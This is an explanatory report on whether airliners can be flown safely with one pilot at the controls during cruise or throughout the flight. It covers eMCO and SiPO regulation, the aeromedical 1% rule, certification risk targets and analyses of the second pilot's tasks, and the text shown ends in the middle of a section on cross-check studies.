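# Assuring the safety of reduced-crew operations with increasingly autonomous systems

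## What reduced-crew operations are and who wants them

In a reduced-crew operation, fewer people than the accepted minimum run a vehicle or plant, and automation or remote staff do the rest of the work. Shipping companies, nuclear operators and robotaxi firms are all pursuing versions of this, but the most developed proposal concerns airliners. Large passenger jets fly with two pilots at the controls. Since about 2019, manufacturers have been asking regulators to let one pilot fly alone for part of a long flight, and some in the industry envisage one pilot for the whole flight. European regulators responded by requiring an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new operation must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Judging whether a proposal meets that condition requires understanding the second pilot's role.

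### The two-pilot flight deck

An airliner's pilots have ranks, captain and first officer, and separate roles, pilot flying and pilot monitoring. The captain commands the whole flight, but either pilot can take either role, and crews commonly swap from one flight to the next. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, sometimes by hand but mostly by instructing the autopilot. The pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and watches both the instruments and the other pilot. That last duty matters a good deal to the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA). In August 2025 they submitted *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets world aviation standards. The paper describes the pilot monitoring as someone who looks out for errors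 or failing judgement in the pilot flying and can take the controls quickly if that pilot falls ill.

Much of this protection comes from the cross-check, in which one crew member independently checks another's action or decision. If an engine catches fire, for example, one pilot puts a hand on the switch that will shut it down and names the engine, and the other confirms that it is the burning one before the first pilot moves the switch. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions in Europe, points out in *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2021) that current procedures depend on such checks at every step, from recognising the situation to choosing and carrying out the procedure.

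A second pilot who notices a problem but doesn't speak up adds little to safety. In December 1978, the crew of a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain worked on a landing-gear fault. His colleagues could see that fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. After accidents like this one, airlines began to teach crew resource management, the practice of sharing information, tasks and doubts within a crew. The training teaches first officers to speak up and captains to listen.

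### eMCO, SiPO and the rest pilots already take

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of reduced-crew operations. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot is alone at the controls for long stretches of the cruise while the other rests. Both are in their seats for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is aboard.

Pilots already sleep in flight. European rules allow controlled rest, a nap of at most 45 minutes in the pilot's own seat, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking back control. On very long flights, airlines use augmented crews, with a third or fourth pilot aboard so that pilots can take turns in a bunk while two remain at the controls.

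| Arrangement | Pilots aboard | Awake at the controls in cruise | Length of rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled rest | 2 | 1 | up to 45 minutes |
| Augmented crew | 3 or 4 | 2 | often several hours |
| eMCO | 2 | 1 | about 2 to 2½ hours |
| SiPO | 1 | 1 | none |

In a study by the Dutch and German aerospace centres for EASA, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expect each solo segment of an eMCO flight to last 120 to 150 minutes. So eMCO would leave one pilot awake alone, as in controlled rest, while the other sleeps for close to as long as in an augmented crew. It would also make this a routine way of staffing the flight rather than an occasional remedy for tiredness.

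Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that a solo segment could begin only if the autopilot was engaged, there was no failure that would force the crew to end the segment, and no weather or airspace problems were expected. The pilots would first brief each other on the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something went wrong. If any of the conditions no longer held, the lone pilot would wake the other and the flight would return to two-pilot operation. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the original terms of reference for new European rules, made that return possible at any time, except when a pilot is incapacitated.

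SiPO has no such fallback, because there is no second pilot to wake, so the ECA wants regulators to treat the two concepts separately. The European Union's *An Approach to New Operational Concepts Involving Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly, instead called eMCO a stepping stone towards SiPO. Both views can be right, because experience with eMCO would help a later applicant for SiPO but would not include solo take-offs or landings.

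### Automation that takes decisions

An ordinary autopilot holds the height and heading that a pilot has chosen. An increasingly autonomous system takes over some of the monitoring, planning or decisions that people used to handle, but it does not run everything alone. The Airbus A350 has a function that starts an emergency descent if the cabin loses pressure and the crew does not react. Garmin's Autoland, which manufacturers fit to some light aircraft and small business aircraft, can choose an airport, broadcast its plan by radio and land when the pilot no longer responds. Other systems use a camera to monitor the pilot's eyes for signs of falling asleep. EASA expected an eMCO aircraft to have similar functions that would help manage the aircraft's failures, detect an incapacitated pilot and reduce the remaining pilot's workload.

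Engineers often describe such functions with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle of the scale is where most of the difficulty lies for a small crew:

- at level 4 the computer suggests one course of action;
- at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves;
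- at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
- at level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

At all of these levels, someone still has to supervise and understand the situation well enough to recognise a bad choice. At level 6, they have limited time to do so. The A350's emergency descent is roughly at this level. One aircraft can have functions at several levels, so it makes little sense to give the whole aircraft one number. The important questions are which functions a lone pilot would have to supervise, and how many at the same time.

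### From five crew members to two

After the Second World War, a long-haul airliner could have five people on its flight deck: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements, later replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel, was the last of the three to go. In 1981, amid a dispute over that job in the United States, President Reagan appointed a task force on crew complement led by John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new DC-9-80, and that safety did not justify a third crew member on that aircraft or on the coming generation, which included the Boeing 757 and 767 and the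 Airbus A310. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, had argued for three crew members but accepted the result. By the end of the decade, even a new Boeing 747 needed only two pilots.

Supporters of reduced crews find this history encouraging. The European Union told ICAO that crews had shrunk steadily over the decades as technology advanced, while safety had improved. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because each earlier step removed a specialist and left two people who could do each other's job, whereas the next step would remove that duplication. The 1981 task force could also draw on about fifteen years of airline service by two-pilot jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737, but no comparable record exists for large jets with one pilot at the controls.

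### The case for a smaller crew

Airbus and the French business-jet maker Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of eMCO on large aircraft, Travel Tomorrow reported. The International Coordinating Council of Aerospace Industries Associations (ICCAIA), which represents manufacturers worldwide, made the general case for eMCO to ICAO in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2022). It divided jet airliners into four generations by their degree of automation and said that automation in the later two had reduced the rate of fatal accidents. The newest generation has flight envelope protection, software that stops pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. This helps prevent loss of control, one of the main causes of fatal accidents. On this basis, ICCAIA argued that existing technology, with suitable procedures, training and cockpit design, could support one pilot at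 the controls during "non-critical segments of the cruise phase". It conceded that much work remained before the rest of aviation could accommodate the change.

The safety record behind this argument comes from aircraft flown by two pilots. It shows that more automation makes a two-pilot crew safer, but not how much of that gain would remain with one pilot. The evidence for the related claim that fewer people means fewer human errors is also incomplete. Investigators count the accidents they attribute to pilot error, but, as the European Union acknowledged, there is little data on the accidents that pilots prevent.

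The manufacturers' second argument is that pilots would rest better. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* (2023) described a pilot sleeping properly in a rest area instead of catnapping in the cockpit. Airbus has presented eMCO as an answer to pilot fatigue in parts of the world where fatigue is a problem.

Reduced-crew operations could also save money. AVweb noted that airlines could send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four, and that supporters saw this as a help with the pilot shortage. The European Union doubted that the savings would be large, since a pilot working alone would need more skill, the ground support would cost money, and manufacturers would have to develop and certify new cockpits. Tighter duty limits for lone pilots, which the ECA expects would be necessary, would reduce the savings further.

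### The case for keeping two pilots

The unions' central objection is that present automation cannot match the redundancy a second pilot provides. Fortune (2022) cited the best-known example, the January 2009 flight in which Chesley Sullenberger and Jeffrey Skiles landed an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River after geese had disabled both engines. Everyone survived. This is a better argument against SiPO than against eMCO, because the birds struck shortly after take-off, when an eMCO flight would also have both pilots in their seats. Another case on the ECA's list, Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, is more relevant to eMCO because it happened during cruise. The Airbus A330's flight computers reacted to false sensor data by pitching the aircraft sharply down.

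The ECA also asks why, if the new technology is ready and makes flying safer, it shouldn't be installed now in cockpits with two pilots. The manufacturers' safety argument doesn't require a pilot to leave the cockpit. The reasons for that part of the proposal are rest, cost and the supply of pilots.

On rest, IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA reply that eMCO lets one pilot rest but tires the other, and they cite early findings from the EASA-funded research that the pilot left alone is more fatigued. ALPA's lawyer Dave Semanchik wants other countries to adopt better fatigue and rest rules, "not fewer pilots" (quoted in Francis, 2025, *RCO Update*). On pilot supply, the federations warn that first officers learn to command by working beside captains, and that less shared time in the cockpit would weaken this apprenticeship just as many experienced pilots retire.

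ALPA, the ECA and IFALPA have campaigned together since June 2023 under the name "Safety Starts with 2", and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined them in December 2026. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* traces the decision to a resolution of the federation's 2024 congress, where unions representing nearly 16.5 million workers voted to oppose eMCO and any later cut in crews. The federation is openly motivated in part by jobs, and its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, warns that cuts would come next to the cabin, the ramp and the control tower. Manufacturers also have an interest in sales, and airlines in lower wage bills. Neither side's interest determines whether one pilot is safe enough, and the European Union sensibly advised regulators to hear the employment concerns too and explain openly which of them fall outside a safety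 assessment.

### The rules in late 2026

European law requires two pilots at the controls for commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA notes that at night or on instruments, a single pilot may fly only a turboprop with nine seats or fewer. In the United States, Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs the scheduled airlines, requires at least two pilots regardless of aircraft size.

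The European timetable for changing this has slipped repeatedly. Airbus once offered FedEx a freighter version of the A350 that would enter service in 2026 with some reduced-crew approvals, according to Aviation Week's *Single-Pilot Operations Are Under Increased Scrutiny*. In early 2023 EASA was considering limited solo flying from 2027. It later moved its decision to the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. In 2025, EASA concluded from its research that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety for eMCO with current cockpits. It turned to "smart cockpits", meaning new aids and pilot monitoring for crews of two, and left open a return to reduced crews if that equipment proves useful in normal service. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) renames the eMCO rulemaking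 task to refer to smart cockpits and lists it as on hold.

Rules for artificial intelligence in aviation are advancing separately. EASA plans its first decisions on them for 2027. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular fields of aviation. Such rules could one day govern the automation in a reduced-crew aircraft, but they do not change the number of pilots.

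Smaller crews face political opposition in the United States. Francis, writing for ALPA, counts 190 members of the House and 35 senators who signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. The FAA has meanwhile become stricter about a different class of aircraft, business jets. *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the agency withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two.

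Discussion of eMCO at ICAO has died down. Manufacturers and European governments both asked the 2022 Assembly to start work on it, but by Francis's account its supporters put forward no paper at the next Assembly, in 2025. eMCO is also absent from the topics that ICAO's Flight Operations Panel discussed that year, which Barsanti (2026) lists in *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Flight Operations Panel (FLTOPSP)*. ALPA does not think the matter is over. In remarks that AirlineGeeks reported in *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished* (2025), its first vice president, Wendy Morse, described the slowdown as a pause. EASA's position gives her view some support, since it makes any return to the idea depend on what new cockpit equipment can do.

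## Setting the safety target

In its description of the eMCO rulemaking task, EASA asks for "an equivalent or higher level of safety" but attaches no number to it. The term has an older use in aircraft certification, where an authority may accept a design that breaks the letter of a rule if other features make up for it. It is harder to apply to a whole way of operating an aircraft, because "equivalent" could then mean any of the following:

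- equal accident risk: a flight with the smaller crew is no more likely to end in an accident than the same flight with two pilots;
- equal protection in every scenario: whatever goes wrong, the smaller crew copes at least as well as two pilots would;
- equal risk overall: the smaller crew may cope worse with some events if it copes better with others and the total does not rise.

### What each reading demands

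Equal accident risk is what matters to passengers, but nobody can measure it before the operation starts, and measuring it afterwards takes a very long time. Suppose the target were one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours. By a standard statistical rule, airlines would need about 30 million hours without a fatal accident to be 95% confident of meeting it. A hundred aircraft, each flying 4,500 hours a year, would take about 67 years to fly that many hours.

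Analysts can estimate overall risk in advance if they know how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome tends to be. If the safety target is overall risk, an applicant can offset more risk in one scenario with less in another. For example, an applicant could concede that eMCO delays the discovery of a sick pilot in cruise, but argue that it provides two better-rested pilots for landing. Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether pilots would be better rested, so that benefit has not yet been quantified.

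Analysts can assess a target of equal protection in every scenario without estimating probabilities. For each scenario, they identify what the second pilot contributes and look for something that would replace it. The target is strict because they must find a replacement in every scenario, however rare.

EASA's contractors planned to calculate risks but ended up judging scenarios one by one. *Report on Baseline Risk Framework for eMCOs* (Roelen, 2023) lists 26 cruise scenarios, from a fuel leak to a security threat, and presents each as a branching sequence of events. Each sequence starts with an event that requires crew action and branches wherever a later event could change the outcome. If analysts assign a probability to every branch, they can calculate how often the sequence ends badly. Combining this frequency with the severity of each outcome gives a risk that they can compare with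 the risk of two-pilot operations.

The final report by Rutten and colleagues contains no such calculation. For every scenario in which a cross-check was lost, they concluded that equivalent safety would require a system or procedure to provide one. Yet the definition of eMCO in both documents calls for an "equivalent overall level of safety", which suggests that offsets are allowed.

The negative finding of 2025 therefore means that in some situations nobody had shown a replacement as good as the second pilot, not that anyone had calculated a higher accident rate for eMCO. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the project report's caveat that the finding holds "within the limits of the research". An applicant could still argue for equal risk overall, but would have to supply the missing probabilities.

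The choice of baseline matters too. Controlled rest already leaves one pilot alone, so Rutten and colleagues rate an unplanned end to an eMCO segment as about as risky as waking a colleague early from such a rest. But this comparison is per event, and lone pilots would face the event more often under eMCO.

Small aircraft make a poor baseline, although many legally need only one pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, reject simply extending the small-aircraft rules to airliners. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, and they allow single-pilot flights partly because a crash would kill fewer people. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

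### Failure probabilities and the pilot's response

Aircraft systems have had numerical safety targets for decades. Certification engineers classify each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, and the worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. Roelen used the same severity classes for his scenarios but left out the numerical targets, which come from European and American certification guidance.

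| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller margins, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work that the crew may not do its tasks accurately, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
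| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour came from a rough calculation. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. The figure therefore applies to each condition separately, rather than to the aircraft as a whole. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

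Pilots affect these calculations mainly through how failures are classified. If engineers expect the crew to notice and correct a failure, they may class it as major instead of catastrophic, which allows it to happen 10,000 times as often. They do not usually include the probability that the crew will succeed, because the guidance treats rates of crew error as impractical to quantify. The calculation in effect assumes that the crew will succeed. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) see this as a main obstacle to reducing crews. Present methods rely on automation handing authority to a human when something goes wrong, and a smaller crew has less capacity to take over.

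The Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed what can happen when a safety assessment is wrong about how pilots will respond to a failure. The aircraft's MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and counter it within about four seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

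The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions in September 2019. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that would cause it. The test pilots therefore did not get the stall warning and conflicting speed and height readings that the two crews had. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

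In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes. These assessments must use realistic pilot response times and consider a failure's effects on the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must also give the FAA the assumptions behind them. The certification rules require aircraft systems to inform the crew of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act.

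Both MAX crews had two pilots. An eMCO applicant would have to show how a pilot can realistically be expected to respond after two hours alone in cruise, with several alerts sounding and nobody to confirm the diagnosis. Some failures might also be classed as more severe. If a failure gives two pilots significantly more work but overloads one, it goes from major to hazardous, and its permitted probability falls by a factor of 100. The assessments for today's airliners assume a crew of two, so the applicant would need to review them.

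### The 1% rule

Doctors who assess pilots' fitness to fly have a numerical target of their own. The chapter *Flight Crew Incapacitation* in ICAO's Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine derives it from a limit of one fatal accident, from any cause, in 10 million flight hours. Human failure may account for a tenth of that risk, and medical incapacitation for a tenth of the human share. This leaves one fatal accident in a billion hours. The 1% rule converts that target into a limit for the individual pilot:

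1. A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year has a chance of about one in a million in any given hour, because a year has 8,760 hours.
2. The rule treats incapacitation as dangerous only near the ground. On a one-hour flight this means the first and last three minutes, or 10% of the time, which reduces the risk to one in 10 million.
3. In 1% of those cases the second pilot fails to take over safely, which brings the risk to one in a billion.

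Under the "1% rule", a pilot whose predicted risk of incapacitation exceeds 1% a year is unfit for two-pilot commercial flying. European authorities adopted the rule, but the FAA had not by 2023, according to *Refreshing the "1% Rule" as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023). Canada allows 2%, or 5% for a pilot who flies with a certified safety copilot. In *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (Evans, 2009), ICAO's then head of aviation medicine said that the rule made medical decisions more consistent and that unions accepted it. He also acknowledged that many illnesses, especially psychiatric ones, are not well suited to such calculations.

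The estimate that second pilots fail 1% of the time comes from a British airline's simulator checks, which Chapman published in 1984. In 800 exercises, one pilot feigned a subtle incapacitation at a critical moment and nothing else went wrong. Observers judged that two of them, or 1 in 400, would have ended in a crash. The rule's designers raised this rate to 1 in 100 because the crews knew an incapacitation was coming.

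Other simulator results were worse. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) summarises a further 500 of Chapman's exercises, which combined the incapacitation with a major system failure. Eight of them (1.6%) would have ended in crashes. An older study by Harper and colleagues also tested subtle incapacitation. A quarter of its sessions ended in a simulated accident, although the crews insisted they would not have let it happen in a real aircraft.

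Greenhaw and Tvaryanas updated the other numbers. They assumed two-hour flights and found that aircraft spend about 3% of their time below 1,500 feet, not 10%. With the 1% failure rate unchanged, the risk falls to about 0.35 fatal accidents per billion hours. They still assumed that incapacitation in cruise never causes an accident because the other pilot always takes over, which is the assumption that matters most for reduced crews.

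### The same calculation without the second pilot

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas give a formula that makes this assumption explicit:

accidents per hour = N × [P × C + (1 − P) × K]

N is the number of incapacitations per hour and P is the share of the flight that is critical. C is the chance that an incapacitation in the critical period causes an accident, and K is the same chance for the rest of the flight. The 1% rule sets N at one per million hours, P at 10%, C at 1% and K at zero.

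In SiPO, K can no longer be zero, because if the pilot collapses in mid-ocean, automation or a remote pilot must fly the aircraft to an airport and land it. If this replacement fails equally often in all phases, C and K are equal and P drops out. The accident rate is then N multiplied by the replacement's failure rate.

In eMCO, both pilots are in their seats for take-off and landing, so the new risk comes from the solo segments. The table assumes these segments make up half the flight and leaves out the small risk that remains in the two-pilot phases. Both columns use the rule's limit of one incapacitation per million hours.

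| Incapacitations that the replacement handles safely | SiPO: fatal accidents per billion hours | eMCO: fatal accidents per billion hours from solo segments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

SiPO needs a replacement for the second pilot that succeeds 99.9% of the time. A 99% success rate would match the rule's assumption about a second pilot near the ground, but SiPO would still miss the target by a factor of ten because the replacement would also have to handle every incapacitation in cruise. eMCO needs a success rate of about 99.8% across three steps combined: detecting the incapacitation, keeping the aircraft stable, and waking a pilot who then takes control. If each step worked 99.9% of the time, all three would work 99.7% of the time, narrowly missing the requirement.

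Whether eMCO passes here depends on what "equivalent" means. The rule counts the risk from incapacitation in cruise as zero with two pilots, which no replacement can match. If "equivalent" means equal protection in every scenario, eMCO would fail even with a replacement that worked 99.99% of the time, but if it means a limit on total risk, eMCO would pass easily. The zero is a simplification, so a fair comparison would first need a realistic figure for two-pilot crews.

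### How often pilots are incapacitated

The 1% in the rule is an upper limit for an individual, and the average pilot's risk is lower. Published rates differ in what they count and in their units. The last column of this table gives them all in events per million hours.

| Source | Events counted | Published rate | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rule | Limit for one pilot | 1% a year | 1.1 |
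| Evans and Radcliffe (2012) | Incapacitation of UK commercial pilots, on or off duty | 0.25% a year | 0.29 |
| DeJohn and colleagues | Incapacitation in flight on US airlines | 0.045 per 100,000 flight hours | 0.45 |
| Rutten and colleagues | Subtle incapacitation that a fellow pilot noticed | 2 per 1,000 flight hours | 2,000 |

In *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, Evans and Radcliffe reported 40 incapacitations, including four sudden deaths, among 16,145 pilots in 2004. They suggested that the resulting rate could help set an acceptable risk for single-pilot commercial flying. At that rate, a SiPO replacement would need to succeed about 99.65% of the time instead of 99.9%. But the rate is an average across ages, and men in their sixties had five times the risk of men in their forties.

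DeJohn and colleagues found 39 incapacitations and 11 lesser impairments on US airlines between 1993 and 1998. Their denominator appears to be hours flown by aircraft, so with two pilots aboard, the rate per pilot would be roughly half the figure in the table. In their SiPO report, Rutten and colleagues misquote DeJohn's rate as 0.45 per 10 million flight hours, ten times too low. In their eMCO report, they put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, but don't say whether this is per hour, per flight or per year.

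The rate in the last row of the table is the most troubling for single-pilot operations. It comes from a survey in which 4,161 European pilots gave information on incapacitation or impairment, and it is more than 4,000 times the rate that DeJohn and colleagues found. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the survey relied on pilots' recollections, did not define subtle incapacitation and probably included severe tiredness. Most such episodes would not have led to an accident. Still, the 1% rule covers only rare medical emergencies, and a pilot flying alone would have no colleague to notice these far more common lapses, as the pilots in the survey had.

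Accident records support the value of the second pilot. Rutten and colleagues cite American data from the 1980s that include 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights. In every case, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and other on-demand flying had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that about 10% of in-flight medical events among Australian civil pilots ended in a fatal accident, all on single-pilot flights.

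Having a second pilot has not always prevented accidents when the other pilot was incapacitated. DeJohn and colleagues cite a review of 17 airline pilots who died on duty between 1961 and 1968, in which five of the deaths led to accidents that killed 148 people. ICAO introduced incapacitation training for two-pilot crews in the 1970s, and *Flight Crew Incapacitation* credits this training with reducing the risk. The same chapter says the 1% rule cannot be applied to a solo pilot in public transport, because the calculation depends on having someone to take over. National regulators make a similar distinction. For example, New Zealand CAA's *Medical Incapacitation* describes a pilot who has recovered fully from a small heart attack and may qualify for a class 2 medical certificate, but still pose too great a risk to carry passengers alone.

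### How regulators set the minimum crew

An aircraft's type certificate, the authority's approval of its design, sets the number of pilots it needs, while medical limits govern who may fly. Under section 25.1523 of both the American and the European standards for large aircraft, the manufacturer must show that the minimum crew is sufficient for safe operation. The assessment considers each crew member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kinds of flying the certificate allows.

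Appendix D to Part 25 of the American rules lists six workload functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists ten workload factors, including the number and urgency of procedures, the mental and physical effort of handling emergencies, the monitoring that systems need en route, and how far automation can contain a failure without the crew's help. Manufacturers typically analyse the tasks against the time available, compare the design with an aircraft already in service, and have test crews fly normal and abnormal scenarios.

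Approval to fly with one pilot can depend on particular equipment. The HondaJet, a small business jet, may fly with a single pilot only if its autopilot works and the checklists for normal and emergency procedures are within reach. Regulators can also make exceptions to the certified minimum crew. The Cessna Citation exemptions that the FAA has now withdrawn affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

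Rutten and colleagues point out that if Europe dropped its operating rule requiring two pilots, the certification standard could in principle allow SiPO, provided the manufacturer showed that one pilot could do all the work safely. The tenth workload factor in Appendix D is the incapacitation of a crew member, but it applies only where the operating rules require at least two pilots. If a regulator changed those rules to permit one, the minimum-crew assessment would no longer cover incapacitation, even though it matters most when there is only one pilot.

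The six functions also omit cross-checking. A workload test can show that one pilot has time to select a diversion airport, but not how often a second pilot would have caught a bad choice. A pilot with a manageable workload may still not be alert. In one of the eMCO simulator studies that Rutten and colleagues describe, lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower, yet 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo segment.

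## Listing the second pilot's work and reassigning it

Anyone who proposes to remove a pilot needs a fuller list of that pilot's work than the six workload functions. They then need to assign each item to the remaining pilot, a machine, or someone else on the aircraft or on the ground. Alves and colleagues drew up such a list in the ARIAS project, in which engineers from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International worked out what a machine would have to do to replace one of two pilots.

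### Task analysis

The team used cognitive work analysis, a method that describes what a job requires without fixing the order of the steps. This is useful because a machine may do a pilot's task by quite different means. The work had four stages:

1. An experienced corporate-jet pilot helped the team list the activities in each phase of flight, from planning to landing, without assigning them to anyone.
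2. For three scenarios, the team sorted the tasks into those of the pilot flying, those of the pilot monitoring and those they share.
3. For each of the smallest tasks, they noted what triggers it, what information the pilot needs, what the pilot does and what should result.
4. They turned these notes into requirements for what a machine would have to know, do and communicate.

The three scenarios were a cruise from Seattle towards Phoenix with icing and a blocked pressure sensor, an approach to Phoenix, and an emergency landing after one pilot falls ill. During the approach, controllers change the runway. The crew then has to acknowledge the new clearance, check the chart for the new runway and load the new approach into the flight management computer, all while flying the aircraft. A lone pilot would have to do all of this or hand part of it over.

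The team grouped the tasks under eleven headings.

| Category | Example of the work | Difficulty in giving it to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument monitoring | Compare height, speed and heading with what they should be | The machine may receive different data from what the pilot sees on the display |
| System monitoring | Combine several readings to decide whether to abandon an approach | Terms such as "stable approach" need exact definitions |
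| Environment monitoring | Look out for traffic, cloud and ice | It needs cameras or radar, and must interpret the images correctly |
| Flight controls and navigation | Set the autopilot, flaps and speed brakes | The pilot may not notice a change |
| Manual flying | Fly by hand with the autopilot off | The machine must also do the monitoring, in case the pilot is disabled |
| Crew communication | Confirm, question and explain actions | People point, nod and say things like "reset that" |
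| Air traffic control | Recognise the call sign and read back instructions | Accents and wording vary |
| Reference material | Look up charts, manuals and power settings | Pilot and machine may have different editions |
| Calculations | Work out wind components and convert units | Results depend on correct inputs |
| Troubleshooting and checklists | Work through a suspected fuel leak | The machine must decide what to do if a step fails |
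| Ground manoeuvring | Taxi without hitting anything | Data on wingtip clearance may be missing |

This list is a starting point, since it rests on interviews with one pilot, who flew corporate jets, and the detailed analysis leaves out take-off. An applicant for SiPO would have to cover every phase of flight with pilots who fly the aircraft type, while an applicant for eMCO could concentrate on cruise and the return to two-pilot flying.

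Much of what pilots know is also hard to get from an interview. A steady loss of airspeed, for example, can mean that ice is forming on the wings, but how large a loss is significant depends on the aircraft. A pilot who knows the type well will suspect ice sooner than a novice. Alves and colleagues found no systematic record of such rules of thumb that could be used to write requirements, so an applicant who relied only on manuals would miss them.

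### Work that no checklist names

Alves and colleagues suggest that the main reason for having two pilots may be the second opinion. On a routine flight the monitoring pilot usually agrees at once, so this work is hard to notice. It becomes important when something unusual happens and the two need to confer.

In a simulator experiment that Rutten and colleagues describe, a pilot alone in cruise had to deal with a medical emergency in the cabin and at first chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody noticed the error until after the resting pilot had returned to the cockpit. A single case gives no error rate, but this one shows that a task list can miss the second pilot's role in questioning decisions. The list would assign "Select a diversion airport" to the lone pilot, who did carry it out, but with nobody there to question the choice.

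Pilots also notice when a colleague is unwell, tired or confused, and they do so without a procedure, from a missed radio call or an odd reply. ARIAS turns part of this into requirements for the machine, which should check that the pilot is responsive, look for unusual actions, and make its alerts more urgent if the pilot doesn't answer within a set time. These checks would detect an unresponsive pilot more easily than one with poor judgement.

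Pilots also learn about turbulence ahead or nearby aircraft by hearing other pilots on the same radio frequency, known as the "party line". A sleeping pilot misses this, but Rutten and colleagues consider the loss small in cruise, citing 1995 research that found party-line information had limited value there. They suggest giving the returning pilot a summary of relevant messages, nearby traffic and weather. They also suggest that eMCO might require controllers and pilots to exchange text messages, which would leave a written record and reduce mishearing. Listening to the party line looks like the easiest of the second pilot's informal tasks to replace.

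The second pilot's company may be harder to replace than the other work. Talking to each other helps pilots stay alert and lets each hear when the other is tiring, though it isn't on any checklist. In one of the EASA-funded simulator studies, lone pilots said they were bored throughout the solo segment.

### How often cross-checks catch errors

A replacement for the second pilot has to match what second pilots actually achieve, which is some way short of perfect. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports on 60 ordinary flights by three airlines in two countries. Observers in the cockpit used a structured method to record how crews used checklists and monitored the flight. They also noted deviations in aircraft control, navigation, communication and planning, and whether the crew spotted and corrected them.

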